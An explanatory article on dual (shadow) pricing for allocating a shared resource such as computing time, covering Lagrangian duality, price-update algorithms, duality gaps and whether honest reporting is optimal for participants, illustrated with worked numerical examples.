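# Dual pricing for shared resources and whether it is incentive compatible

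## Background: a shared resource, private valuations and a price

Dual pricing divides a limited resource, such as network bandwidth or computing time, among users who together want more than there is. Every user pays the same price per unit, and the operator looks for the price at which the users' total requests equal the supply. The name comes from optimization theory, where a limit such as "the total may not exceed 12 units" has a dual variable, or Lagrange multiplier, which measures the value gained per unit when the limit is raised slightly. Dual pricing uses this variable as the price per unit.

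Dual pricing appeals to engineers because no one has to know what the resource is worth to every user. But it depends on the users' own requests, and a user who understands how the price is set may do better by asking for less than it wants. Economists call a scheme incentive compatible if users do best by answering honestly. Dual pricing is incentive compatible only under certain conditions.

*Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes a large market of this general kind at Google, where teams share several hundred thousand specialized chips for training machine-learning models. Administrators used to assign chips to teams every quarter or half-year, after long negotiations, and the assignments then stayed more or less fixed. In the market, each team receives an income of credits, and software bids on its behalf. Roughly once a minute, the system computes the price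 at which demand matches supply for each type of chip. A team that needs d chips and bids b credits receives d chips if its bid covers them at the price p, and b/p chips otherwise. On average, 93% of the chips of one popular type were in use in the market pool, compared with 75% in a conventional pool of similar size. Differences between the two pools' workloads may explain some of that gap.

The case for a price is that the knowledge needed to allocate resources is divided. Google's administrators know the company's goals but not how urgent a given job is, or whether it could run next week or in another building. Engineers know this about their own jobs but know little about anyone else's. Stokely, Winget and colleagues built an experimental market at Google in the late 2000s, and in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2025) they give the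 same reason for abandoning hand-set quotas. Quotas work in a small, uniform system, but the operator of a large and varied one would need far more information than they could gather.

### Valuations, payoffs and efficiency

An *agent* is a participant, such as a team, a phone or a company, that wants part of the resource and acts for its own benefit. The *center* announces prices, collects reports, and decides how much of the resource each agent gets and how much it pays. Agent i's *valuation* is a function v_i(x), known only to agent i, that gives how much money an amount x of the resource is worth to that agent.

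That last assumption can hold even in engineering, where standard formulas predict how a device will perform with a given amount of bandwidth. Gao, Zhao and Shen (2015), in *Network Utility Maximization based on Incentive Mechanism for Truthful Reporting*, distinguish a device's performance from the value of that performance. The center may be able to calculate what energy efficiency a phone will reach, but the same efficiency matters more when the phone has 8% of its battery left than when it has 20%, and the center knows the battery level only from the phone's report.

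An agent's *payoff* is its valuation of what it gets minus its *payment*:

payoff of agent i = v_i(x_i) − payment of agent i

Subtracting what an agent pays from its valuation makes sense only if both are in money and the agent values the money it saves. Google's credits only partly meet these conditions. Business units pay real dollars for their purchasing power, but a team can spend its credits only on chips, so a team with credits to spare has less reason to economize than the formula implies.

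A small example will serve throughout. Three agents share 12 units of computing time, and their valuations are

v_1(x) = 10x − x²/2,  v_2(x) = 8x − x²/2,  v_3(x) = 6x − x²/2.

Agent 1 values the first bit of computing time at a rate of 10 per unit, and that rate falls by 1 with each unit it already has. The rate reaches zero at 10 units, so agent 1 would ask for 10 units if the time were free. The other two agents would ask for 8 and 6, bringing the total to 24, twice the amount available.

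An *efficient allocation* is a feasible division that maximizes the sum of the true valuations. Engineers often call any division efficient if it leaves nothing idle, but such a division may not maximize that sum. Splitting the time equally, 4 units each, leaves nothing idle and produces values of 32, 24 and 16, or 72 in total. Giving the agents 6, 4 and 2 units produces 42, 24 and 10, or 76 in total.

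Johari (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in Market Mechanisms for Resource Allocation*, gives the standard reason for maximizing the sum even though agent 3 prefers the equal split, which is that the agents can pay one another. Moving from the equal split to (6, 4, 2) raises agent 1's value by 10 and lowers agent 3's by 6. If agent 1 then pays 8 to agent 3, both end up 2 better off and agent 2 loses nothing. Whenever a division falls short of the maximum sum, some reallocation with side payments leaves someone better off and no one worse off.

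The argument shows that such payments are possible, but a mechanism need not make them. It also assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to everyone. Johari concedes that people with different incomes value money differently, and that a community may care more about fairness than about the total. The assumption about money is easier to accept for departments of one firm than for households.

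### The allocation problem and the price inside it

With n agents and a capacity C, the center would like to solve

maximize Σ v_i(x_i)  subject to  Σ x_i ≤ C  and  x_i ≥ 0 for every i.

This treats the resource as infinitely divisible, which real resources rarely are. A training job at Google may need 64 chips arranged in a 4 × 4 × 4 block, but prices in the market there don't depend on the arrangement. Sivan and colleagues report that in about 1% of cases a team is entitled to enough chips but cannot find them in the arrangement it needs.

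A short argument shows what a solution must look like. Write v_i′(x) for agent i's *marginal value*, the rate at which its valuation rises as it receives a little more. Suppose one agent's marginal value is 6 and another's is 2, and the second agent holds some of the resource. Moving a sliver from the second to the first then raises the total, by about 4 times the size of the sliver. The division was not efficient. So in an efficient division every agent that receives something has the same marginal value, and an agent that receives nothing would value its first sliver at no more than that. Calling the common number λ,

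v_i′(x_i) = λ if x_i > 0,  and  v_i′(0) ≤ λ if x_i = 0.

In the example, the marginal values are 10 − x_1, 8 − x_2 and 6 − x_3. At (6, 4, 2) all three equal 4, so λ = 4. If there were only 2 units to share, agent 1 would get both and λ would be 8. Agent 3 would get nothing because its marginal value is at most 6.

The argument requires valuations to be *concave*, meaning that each further unit adds less value than the one before. Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2018), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, associate concave valuations with "elastic" network traffic such as file transfers, where extra speed always helps. The valuation for a video call has a different shape, because the call breaks up below a certain rate and gains little above it.

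Without concavity, the division that equalizes marginal values can be the worst one instead of the best. Suppose two agents share 12 units and each values x units at x², so each additional unit is worth more than the last. If they get 6 units each, their marginal values are equal and the total value is 72, but giving all 12 to one agent yields 144. Both agents want all 12 units at any price below 12 and none at any price above it, so total demand can equal 12 only at a price of exactly 12, where each is indifferent between all and none. Gao and colleagues assume strictly concave valuations, which give each agent exactly one best amount at each price.

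This is why λ can serve as a price. Suppose the center charges 4 per unit and lets each agent choose its amount. Agent 1 buys until its marginal value falls to 4, which happens at 6 units. By the same reasoning, the other two stop at 4 and 2 units. The requests total exactly 12, and each agent used only its own valuation to choose its amount.

| | Amount | Value | Payment at price 4 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
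| Agent 1 | 6 | 42 | 24 | 18 |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| Agent 3 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 76 | 48 | 28 |

The payments do not count against efficiency, since the center receives what the agents pay. In communication networks, λ is also called the *shadow price*. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) use this term in the full title of *Rate control in communication networks*, which analyzes methods for setting the rates at which users send data. Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, also use the Lagrange multiplier of the capacity limit as the unit price that every agent pays.

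### Mechanisms and reports

The center cannot work out that the right price is 4 without knowing the agents' valuations, so it has to ask the agents for them. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns the agents' reports into an allocation and a set of payments. *Dual pricing* in the strict sense is one possible payment rule, under which each agent pays the final λ times the amount it receives.

In a *direct* mechanism, each agent reports its entire valuation to the center once. This is easy in the example if everyone knows the general form a_i·x − x²/2, because agent i then need only send the number a_i. Real valuations seldom have such a simple form, and Caragiannis and colleagues point out that an arbitrary valuation function takes infinitely many numbers to describe. Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort (2013), in *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws*, add that an agent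 may not be able to write down its own valuation, that reporting it means giving up all privacy, and that the center must solve what may be a very large problem alone.

An *iterative* mechanism requires agents to reveal less, because they report what they want only at the prices that come up. The center announces a price, each agent answers with the amount it would want at that price, and the center adjusts the price and asks again until demand fits the capacity. These rounds take time and messages, most of which Stokely and colleagues avoided with a hybrid. Each team at Google entered one bid, listing the bundles of resources that would suit it and the most it would pay. A program then responded on the team's behalf as prices rose, with no further input from the team. With around 100 bidders and 100 kinds of resource, the computation took a few minutes.

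A *truthful report* matches the agent's true valuation. A truthful agent reports the valuation itself in a direct mechanism and, in an iterative one, the amount that would be best for it if the announced price were final. Neither format forces an agent to be truthful, and the center usually cannot check. Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility requires truthful reporting to be best for each agent even when others lie, while the weaker ex post form requires this only when the others are truthful.

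Two other requirements often accompany incentive compatibility. A mechanism is *individually rational* if no agent ends up with a negative payoff, so none would have done better by staying out. It is *budget-balanced* if the center never pays out more than it collects. Gao and colleagues note that dual pricing satisfies both. An agent that dislikes the price can request nothing and pay nothing, and the center makes no payments to agents.

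A single price has practical advantages too. The center needs only the total demand at each price, so it does not have to tell the agents apart, which Johari considers important in a system as large as the internet. Stokely and colleagues value a uniform price because it lets a team that lost out see what it would have had to pay, and lets the operator see where to add capacity.

### Price-taking and price-anticipating agents

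In the table above, each agent treated the price of 4 as a fact about the world. An agent that does so is *price-taking*. It chooses x to maximize

v_i(x) − λ·x, with λ fixed.

But the price comes out of the agents' own requests. If one of them asks for less, total demand falls and the price that clears the market falls with it. An agent that takes this into account is *price-anticipating*, and it maximizes

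v_i(x) − λ(x)·x, where λ(x) is the price that results when the agent takes x.

By definition, a price-taking agent does best by answering truthfully. A price-anticipating agent also considers that asking for a little less lowers the price it pays on every unit it still receives. Whether dual pricing is incentive compatible depends on this difference.

An agent may be price-taking because it does not see that its request affects the price, or because the effect is too small to matter. A designer can safely rely only on the second reason, since agents can learn that the effect exists. Johari finds price-taking plausible where a great many individual users each take a tiny part of a network's capacity. He finds it much less plausible where a few service providers buy capacity in bulk, or where only a few firms compete at one point in an electricity grid.

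Google's chip market lies between these cases. Sivan and colleagues prove that it is efficient on the assumption that no single team can noticeably move a price. They do not test this assumption. The system runs one global market for each type of chip because separate markets for each location would have been thin and their prices volatile. Each team therefore has less influence on prices, which makes the assumption more plausible. Company policy also forbids teams to disrupt one another deliberately, a safeguard that does not depend on the price and that a market among strangers would lack.

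With few agents the effect is large. In an example from Tanaka and colleagues, two agents share a single unit, and each bears a cost of (1 − x)² for receiving x instead of the whole. If both answer truthfully, the price settles at 1 and each gets half. Each then bears a shortfall cost of 1/4 and pays 1/2, for a total of 3/4. If the first agent instead asks for one third in every round, whatever the price, and the second still answers truthfully, the price settles at 2/3 and the second agent gets the remaining two thirds. The first agent's shortfall cost rises to 4/9, but it pays only 2/9, so its total falls to 2/3. The second agent's total falls further, to 5/9. The center collects 2/3 instead of 1, and the combined shortfall cost rises from 1/2 to 5/9, so the division is no longer efficient.

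## How to compute the allocation with dual prices

The center can find the efficient division without knowing the valuations if it replaces the capacity limit with a charge. Instead of forbidding the agents to take more than C units in total, it subtracts λ from the objective for every unit they take beyond C and adds λ for every unit they leave unused. The new objective is the *Lagrangian*:

L(x, λ) = Σ v_i(x_i) − λ(Σ x_i − C) = Σ [v_i(x_i) − λx_i] + λC

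In the second form, each bracket contains only one agent's amount, and λC is a constant once λ is fixed. So the center can maximize the whole expression by having each agent maximize its own bracket:

maximize v_i(x) − λx  over x ≥ 0.

A price-taking agent solves exactly this problem when the price is λ per unit. *Pricing in Resource Allocation Games Based on Lagrangean Duality and Convexification* (Harks, 2019) proves that the split works for valuations of any shape, even discontinuous ones, provided that each agent's valuation depends only on what that agent receives.

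### The conditions for the right price

Any λ splits the problem, but only the right one makes the separate answers fit together. The *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions* state what a price and a division must satisfy:

- each x_i maximizes v_i(x) − λx;
- Σ x_i ≤ C and λ ≥ 0;
- λ(Σ x_i − C) = 0.

The last line means that the price can be positive only if the agents use up the resource. In the three-agent example with a capacity of 30, the agents would take 10, 8 and 6 units at a price of zero and leave 6 idle, so λ = 0. A positive price would only discourage them from using units that no one else wants.

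Any division x that meets these conditions at some price λ is efficient. To see why, let y be any other feasible division. Since x_i is agent i's best choice at price λ, switching to y_i can raise the agent's value by at most λ(y_i − x_i). Summed over all agents, the gain from switching to y is therefore at most λ(Σ y_i − Σ x_i). This bound is never positive, because either λ is zero or x already uses all of C and y cannot use more.

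This argument never uses concavity. Concavity matters for whether such a price exists at all. Let D(λ) be the largest value the Lagrangian can take at a given λ:

D(λ) = λC + Σ max over x of [v_i(x) − λx].

D is called the *dual function*, and at every λ ≥ 0 it is at least as large as the best total value, because a feasible division never incurs the charge. *Strong duality* means that the lowest value of D equals the best total value. The λ that gives this lowest value then clears the market. For problems with concave valuations, strong duality holds if some division leaves a little of every resource unused (Dubois-Taine, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2026, *Two-stage stochastic algorithm for solving large-scale (non)-convex separable optimization problems*). With a single resource, giving everyone nothing meets this condition.

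If valuations are strictly concave, each agent has a single best amount at each price, so the optimal price determines the allocation. More generally, the optimal price yields the optimal allocation if the Lagrangian has only one optimum at that price (Davenport and Romberg, Georgia Tech course notes).

### The price update

The center does not know D, but it can observe the slope of D, which at any price is the capacity minus total demand. To move toward the lowest point, it raises the price when demand exceeds capacity and lowers it when demand falls short:

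λ ← max(0, λ + δ(Σ x_i − C)).

The number δ is the *step size*, and the maximum keeps the price from going negative. Repeating this update as the agents respond to each price is called *dual decomposition*.

In the three-agent example, agent i's marginal value is a_i − x, so it demands x = a_i − λ at price λ. Total demand is therefore 24 − 3λ up to a price of 6, where agent 3 drops out. The rounds below start from a price of zero with δ = 0.2 and assume that every agent answers truthfully.

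| Price | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total demand | Excess over 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 24 | 12 |
| 2.4 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| 3.36 | 6.64 | 4.64 | 2.64 | 13.92 | 1.92 |
| 3.744 | 6.256 | 4.256 | 2.256 | 12.768 | 0.768 |
| 4 (limit) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 0 |

The limit is the division found earlier, with payoffs of 18, 8 and 2 and a revenue of 48. D(4) is 76, the total value of that division, as strong duality requires. For prices up to 6, D(λ) is 76 + 1.5(λ − 4)², so it starts at 100 when the price is zero and falls with every round in the table.

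Economists knew this kind of price adjustment long before engineers used it. Léon Walras called it *tâtonnement*, French for groping, and Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz studied it around 1960 as a way to compute efficient allocations. *Distributed Optimization and Statistical Learning via the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (Boyd, Parikh and colleagues, 2011) credits the general idea of dual decomposition to Hugh Everett and cites related work by George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe on large linear programs in the early 1960s. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan later applied the same decomposition to data networks. According to *Notes on Decomposition Methods* (Boyd, Xiao and colleagues, 2008), people first split problems up because they were too large for standard methods. Now they may accept a slower algorithm because it lets separate systems coordinate through a simple protocol.

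### Choosing the step size

Near the solution of the example, each update multiplies the distance between the price and 4 by 1 − 3δ. With δ = 0.2 the factor is 0.4, and seven updates bring the price within 0.01 of 4. With δ = 1/3 the factor is zero, so the first update brings the price to 4. With δ = 1/2 the price overshoots 4 but still converges, going from 0 to 6, 3 and then 4.5.

At δ = 2/3, the price does not converge. If it starts at 2, it jumps to 6, returns to 2, and repeats this cycle forever. At δ = 1 with a starting price of 0, the price alternates between 0 and 12, and the agents request 24 units in one round and none in the next.

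The formula contains a 3 because there are three agents, and each cuts its demand by one unit when the price rises by one. With 300 such agents, δ would have to stay below 2/300, so a step size that works for a small group can fail after more agents join. The center can estimate a safe step from the first two rounds. Total demand fell by 7.2 as the price rose from 0 to 2.4, which is 3 units per unit of price.

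With only one resource, the center can avoid the choice by using bisection, since total demand never rises with the price. It knows that 0 is too low and 10 is too high, so it tries 5, finds a total demand of 9, and concludes that the right price is at most 5. It then tries 2.5 and keeps halving the interval. Boyd and colleagues use bisection in their one-price example.

If demands jump as the price changes, a small constant step may leave the price hovering around the right value. A standard remedy is to shrink the step over time, for instance by using δ/k in round k. Convergence is also much slower. Dubois-Taine and colleagues give the standard guarantee, an error proportional to 1/√T after T rounds, so one more decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many rounds. Every agent must also answer in each round. The method Dubois-Taine and colleagues propose first finds the price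 by sampling agents at random and then constructs the allocation. With 1,000 agents and a target error of 0.01, this reduces the number of answers from ten million to about 32,000, ignoring constant factors.

### Stopping early

In exact arithmetic the price in the example never reaches 4, so the center needs a rule for when to stop. Engineers often compare an upper and a lower bound on the best total value, and the center can stop when the two are close. D(λ) is an upper bound, and the value of any feasible division is a lower bound. Boyd and colleagues report that in a small test problem with two shared resources, the gap between the bounds was very small after about five rounds.

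But this test uses the agents' valuations, which the center in a pricing scheme does not have. It sees only what they ask for. If truthful demand falls short of capacity, that is still enough, because the definition of D gives

D(λ) − Σ v_i(x_i) = λ(C − Σ x_i).

The loss is at most the price times the unused amount. At a price of 4.2, for example, the agents ask for 11.4 units and leave 0.6 unused, so the center knows the loss is at most 2.52. The actual loss is 2.46.

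If demand exceeds capacity, the center has to cut the requests. The simplest method is to scale them all by the same factor. At a price of 3.744, the requests total 12.768, and scaling them to 12 gives about 5.88, 4 and 2.12 units, worth 75.99 out of the full 76. Even after the first round, at a price of zero, scaling gives 5, 4 and 3 units, worth 75, compared with 72 for the equal split.

The payments have a larger error than the values. At a price of 3.744, the center collects about 45 for the twelve units instead of 48, and after the first round it would collect nothing. After scaling, agents also no longer receive the amounts they asked for at the announced price. Agent 1, for example, would buy another 0.38 units at that price.

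The center can avoid cutting anyone's request by starting with a high price. In the example, with a starting price of 10 and δ = 0.2, the price falls toward 4 but never below it, so the demands fit within the capacity in every round. Stopping early then leaves some capacity idle, and the center can bound the loss with the formula above.

### Several resources

With several resources, each gets its own price, and an agent pays the sum of the prices of everything it uses. Boyd and colleagues describe this for a network in which each data flow crosses several links. A flow's price is the sum of the link prices along its route. Each link adjusts its price according to its own traffic, so no part of the network needs information about the whole.

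Suppose that in the three-agent example, agents 1 and 2 also need one unit of storage for each unit of computing time, and only 9 units of storage are available. Their previous allocations of 6 and 4 would require 10 units of storage, so the efficient allocation of computing time becomes 5.5, 3.5 and 3. The price per unit is now 3 for computing time and 1.5 for storage. Agents 1 and 2 therefore pay 4.5 for each unit of computing time with its storage, while agent 3 pays 3. The price of computing time falls from 4 because the storage limit reduces how much the two largest users can use. With 10 or more units of storage, the storage price would be zero and the solution would be the same as in the original example.

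To restore feasibility here, Boyd and colleagues divide each flow by the largest overload on its route. If one link on the route carries 1.2 times its capacity and another 1.5 times, the flow is divided by 1.5. Every link then stays within its limit, though some may have unused capacity.

### When demand is all or nothing at the margin

The price update may not determine an allocation when valuations are concave but not strictly concave. Suppose two agents share 12 units, and each values every unit at 5, up to 10 units. Below a price of 5 they ask for 20 units in total, and above it they ask for none. The right price is 5, but at that price each agent is indifferent between all amounts from 0 to 10, so the price does not determine how to divide the 12 units.

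One remedy is to average each agent's requests over many rounds. As the price stays near 5, both agents ask for 10 units in about 60% of rounds and for nothing in the rest, so each averages 6. Dubois-Taine and colleagues treat this average as the method's standard output, and the method's 1/√T guarantee applies to it.

A faster remedy is to make the agents less jumpy. *Augmented Lagrangian* methods add a quadratic penalty for missing the capacity, which smooths the problem. But the penalty depends on total demand, so the problem no longer splits into one part per agent. The *alternating direction method of multipliers*, or ADMM, gets around this by comparing each agent's request with a personal target. In the version for exchange problems that Boyd and colleagues present in the 2011 monograph, adapted to a fixed capacity that the agents use up, agent i solves

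maximize v_i(x) − λx − (ρ/2)(x − t_i)².

The target t_i is the agent's previous request minus an equal share of the previous round's excess demand, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The center then changes the price by ρ times the new excess demand per agent.

With ρ = 1 and a start at zero, each of the two agents has a target of 6. In the first round, they each ask for 10, their maximum, and the price rises to 4. In the second round, their targets are again 6, they each ask for 7, and the price rises to 5. In the third round, they each ask for 6, and the market clears.

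Boyd and colleagues interpret the penalty as each agent's commitment to help clear the market. No one pays it, and its effect vanishes as the price settles, but it changes what the center asks of the agents. In the second round, an agent facing a price of 4 would prefer 10 units and asks for 7 only because it follows the algorithm. A scheme that relies on ADMM therefore needs agents to follow the procedure even when they take prices as given.

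The center stops ADMM only when excess demand is small and the requests have nearly stopped changing. It checks both because the requests may still be changing when excess demand is small. Boyd and colleagues find that ADMM often reaches modest accuracy within a few tens of rounds but can be very slow to reach high accuracy.

### Indivisible units and the duality gap

Restricting agents to whole units need not, by itself, stop a price from working. With this restriction in the three-agent example, agent 1 would value its sixth unit at 4.5 and its seventh at 3.5. The same values would apply to agent 2's fourth and fifth units and to agent 3's second and third. Any price between 3.5 and 4.5 would still produce the division (6, 4, 2).

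Dual prices can fail when agents need a fixed block of units. Suppose agent A has a job that needs all 12 units and is worth 60, while agent B has one that needs 8 units and is worth 48. Neither job has any value if it gets fewer units. The best allocation gives A everything. But A will pay at most 5 per unit and B will pay up to 6, so at any price A accepts, B wants its 8 units too. At prices between 5 and 6, only B buys, leaving 4 units idle. No price clears the resource or leads to the efficient allocation.

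The dual function's lowest value is 68, at a price of 5, while the best achievable value is 60. The difference of 8, called the *duality gap*, measures the size of the problem. The 68 corresponds to an impossible allocation in which B gets its 8 units and A gets the remaining 4, with credit for a third of its job.

Harks proves that, for any valuations, clearing prices exist exactly when the duality gap is zero. When agents have a finite list of options, he tests for this by relaxing the problem so that an agent may hold a mixture of options, such as one third of "12 units" and two thirds of "nothing". Clearing prices exist if and only if some best solution of the relaxed problem gives every agent one whole option. In the example, the only best solution splits A's job, so no clearing prices exist.

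Harks also identifies families of whole-unit problems that always pass the test, but a guarantee for all whole-unit problems is unlikely. In some problems, each agent can quickly find its own best choice at given prices, although the joint problem is *NP-hard*, meaning that it has no fast general solution unless P = NP. If clearing prices always existed in such a problem, we could use them to solve the joint problem quickly. So unless P = NP, clearing prices sometimes don't exist. Harks shows that this happens even with two senders who transmit whole packets between different points of a network.

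Electricity markets face this problem because a power plant may have to either start up and run above a minimum level or not run at all. *Pricing Optimal Outcomes in Coupled and Non-Convex Markets* describes how power markets take prices from the dual of a relaxed problem and then make side payments to some participants. In the example, if the center sets the price at 5 and gives A all 12 units, A breaks even, but B misses out on the profit of 8 it could have made at that price. A side payment to compensate B would be 8, which equals the duality gap.

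### Why many agents make the problem easier

Suppose there are 100 agents like A, 100 like B, and 1,200 units. The optimal value of the relaxed problem is 6,800. An actual allocation can serve 99 of the B agents and 34 of the A agents, which uses exactly 1,200 units and is worth 6,792. The gap is still 8, but that is now about 0.1% of the relaxed value, down from 12%.

*Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints* (Udell and Boyd, 2014) proves a general version of this. The gap depends on the number of shared limits and on how far individual valuations depart from concavity, but it does not grow with the number of agents. With one resource, the gap is at most the largest value that any single agent could obtain. The paper also shows that this bound cannot be improved. For example, if every agent needs one full unit and values it at 1, and the capacity is just under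 one unit, the relaxed problem has a value of almost 1 while the original problem has a value of 0.

The bound holds for some solutions of the relaxed problem but not all. In another of Udell and Boyd's examples, n agents each need one unit, and slightly less than n units are available. Dividing the supply equally leaves every agent just short and produces no value, while serving n − 1 agents in full loses only one job. To avoid the bad solutions, they maximize a random linear function over the optimal solutions of the relaxed problem, which with probability one selects a solution that meets the bound.

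These results rely on the Shapley–Folkman lemma, which Ross Starr introduced in a study of markets without the usual concavity assumptions. Roughly, the lemma says that the sum of many nonconvex sets is nearly convex. *Asymptotically Strong Dual of Smooth Nonconvex Problems* (2026) shows that, for problems with smooth functions, the gap itself, and not only its share of the total, tends to zero as the number of agents grows.

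These bounds apply when a center computes everyone's allocation. In *Lagrangian Relaxation for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Planning*, Gordon, Varakantham and colleagues instead let the agents choose for themselves. Their example is a theme park where each visitor wants a route through the attractions and every queue has limited room. If many visitors have similar tastes, plain price updates fail to settle, because when one queue's price falls, these visitors all plan to join it, its price rises, and they all leave again.

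The solution is to run the price updates for many rounds and keep every route that a visitor's software proposes. Each visitor then picks one of their own routes at random. Average use of each queue fits its capacity, but actual use varies by chance, so the planner sets some capacity aside as slack. If 100 visitors each join a queue with probability one half, about 50 will join, and a margin of two standard deviations is 10 places, or 20% of the expected 50. With 10,000 visitors, the same margin is 100 places out of 5,000, or 2%.

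Gordon and colleagues prove that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of agents n grows. They assume that no agent accounts for more than a small share of the total value or of any resource, and that a slight cut in capacity never causes a large drop in value. When the number of resources stays fixed, the duality gap as a share of the total shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n. The loss shrinks more slowly because agents pick independently, so the slack has to cover chance variations that a center could avoid by assigning the routes itself.

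## What it means for truthful reporting to be optimal

The price update finds the efficient division only if every agent answers honestly. Whether an honest answer is best for an agent can depend on what the other agents do, which it usually cannot see when it answers. Standards of incentive compatibility differ in their assumptions about the other agents' behavior.

### The standards, from strongest to weakest

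The definitions are simplest in a direct mechanism, where each agent reports a complete valuation once. Let u_i(r_i, r_−i) be agent i's payoff when it reports r_i and everyone else reports r_−i. This payoff always uses agent i's true valuation v_i, even when r_i differs from it.

A mechanism is *dominant-strategy incentive compatible* (DSIC) if

u_i(v_i, r_−i) ≥ u_i(r_i, r_−i)

for every agent i, every true valuation v_i, every alternative report r_i and every combination of reports r_−i. We can pick any agent, give it any valuation and let the others report whatever they like, including lies and mistakes. The agent will still have no report that pays better than the truth. Nisan, who gives this definition in the textbook chapter *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, notes that the preference for truth is weak, so a lie may do equally well.

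A mechanism is *ex post incentive compatible* (EPIC) if

u_i(v_i, v_−i) ≥ u_i(r_i, v_−i)

for every agent i, every alternative report r_i and every combination of true valuations. Here the others tell the truth, but their valuations can be anything. "Ex post" means "after the fact". An agent that later learned everyone's valuation would not regret having been truthful.

*Bayesian* incentive compatibility requires the truth to be best only on average:

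E[u_i(v_i, v_−i)] ≥ E[u_i(r_i, v_−i)],

where the average runs over agent i's beliefs about the others' valuations. Suppose a certain lie gains an agent 3 when the others are busy and costs it 4 when they are not. If the agent thinks both cases equally likely, the lie loses 0.5 on average. If it comes to think the others are busy 60% of the time, the same lie gains 0.2, and the mechanism is no longer Bayesian incentive compatible even though none of its rules have changed.

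| Standard | What the others do | What the agent must know about them |
|---|---|---|
| DSIC | Anything | Nothing |
| EPIC | Report truthfully, with any valuations | That they are truthful |
| Bayesian | Report truthfully, with valuations from a known distribution | That they are truthful, and how likely each combination of valuations is |

Each standard in the table implies the one below it. A DSIC mechanism is EPIC because truthful reporting is optimal whatever the other agents report, including when they report truthfully. An EPIC mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible because an inequality that holds for every combination of valuations also holds on average. Conversely, a mechanism that is Bayesian incentive compatible under every possible belief is EPIC, because those beliefs include certainty about any one combination of valuations.

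A designer can relax any of these standards by allowing an agent to gain up to a small amount ε from lying. This relaxation suits uniform-price schemes. *Uniform-Price Mechanism Design for a Large Population of Dynamic Agents* (2015) aims for approximate DSIC with agents that anticipate their own effect on the price, and conjectures that this effect fades as the population grows. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) describes a looser version called "strategy-proofness in the large". It requires truthful reporting to be approximately optimal only as the number of participants grows without limit, and only when the others report randomly, with every possible report having some chance of occurring.

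Since ε is an amount of money, its importance depends on the stakes. In the three-agent example the truthful payoffs are 18, 8 and 2, so an ε of 1 is about 6% of agent 1's payoff but half of agent 3's. The approximate standard also limits only how much an agent can gain by lying, not how far its report can be from the truth. An agent whose payoff hardly changes with its report loses almost nothing by reporting something far from the truth, which may make the division worse. The center therefore also has to assume that agents won't bother to lie for less than ε, perhaps because working out the best lie takes more effort than the gain is worth. Tanaka and colleagues find this assumption reasonable when the center can make ε as small as it likes by running more rounds.

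### Why DSIC and EPIC coincide in a direct mechanism

In a direct mechanism with private valuations, the two strongest standards, DSIC and EPIC, are equivalent. DSIC requires an inequality to hold for every combination of reports the other agents might send, while EPIC requires it for every combination of valuations they might have, assuming they report truthfully. In a direct mechanism a report is a valuation, so every possible report is the truthful report of some possible agent. Agent i's payoff depends on the others only through their reports, so whether a report of "8x − x²/2" is honest makes no difference to agent i. The two definitions therefore impose the same inequalities.

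The argument fails if an agent's payoff depends on what the others privately know. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, gives an example where two agents each privately observe a 0 or a 1 and report it. Each loses 1 if exactly one of them lies, and otherwise neither loses anything. An agent does best to tell the truth if the other does, whatever the two numbers are, so the mechanism is EPIC. It is not DSIC, because an agent does better to lie if the other lies. Something similar could happen with shared computing time if two teams want chips to test the same idea and one of them has evidence about whether it will work.

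### Iterative mechanisms

In an iterative mechanism, a truthful agent answers every announced price λ with its honest demand, the amount x that maximizes v_i(x) − λx. Some ways of answering do not fit any valuation. For example, honest demand never rises with the price. If x is an agent's best amount at price λ and y is its best amount at a higher price μ, then

v(x) − λx ≥ v(y) − λy  and  v(y) − μy ≥ v(x) − μx.

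Adding the two inequalities gives (μ − λ)(x − y) ≥ 0, so y cannot exceed x when μ > λ. An agent that asks for 3 units at a price of 2 and 5 units at a price of 3 is therefore not being truthful under any valuation, concave or not.

A more serious possibility is that an agent's answers depend on what the others have done. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak, 2022) illustrates this with a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins an item and pays the second-highest bid. With sealed bids, bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. Now suppose the bidders announce their bids in turn. Bidder 1 values the item at 10, and bidder 2 follows the rule "bid 9 if bidder 1 bids 10, and otherwise bid 0". If bidder 1 truthfully bids 10, it wins, pays 9 and gains 1. If it bids 11, it wins, pays nothing and gains 10, so truthful bidding is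 no longer a dominant strategy. The auction is still EPIC, because a truthful bidder 2 would bid its own value whatever bidder 1 bid.

Agents in dual decomposition can also react to one another, because prices reveal information about total demand. In the example with δ = 0.2, the price rises from 0 to 2.4 after the first round. If agent 2 knows the capacity and the step size, it can work out that total demand was 24 and, since it asked for 8 itself, that the others asked for 16. It could then answer one way if the others asked for 16 and another way otherwise.

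Gao and colleagues assume that agents avoid reports that would expose them as untruthful by contradicting the known properties of valuations. This assumption rules out demand that rises with the price, but it would not expose bidder 2. No valuation would produce the rule that connects bidder 2's bid to bidder 1's, but bids of 0 and 9 are both ordinary, and the auctioneer sees only one of them.

Nisan shows that an ex post equilibrium becomes a dominant-strategy equilibrium once the designer removes every action that no truthful agent would take. In an iterative mechanism, the designer would have to remove whole plans like bidder 2's. The designer can do this if agents submit their plans in advance, as teams did in Stokely and colleagues' hybrid at Google, but such a scheme is close to a direct mechanism.

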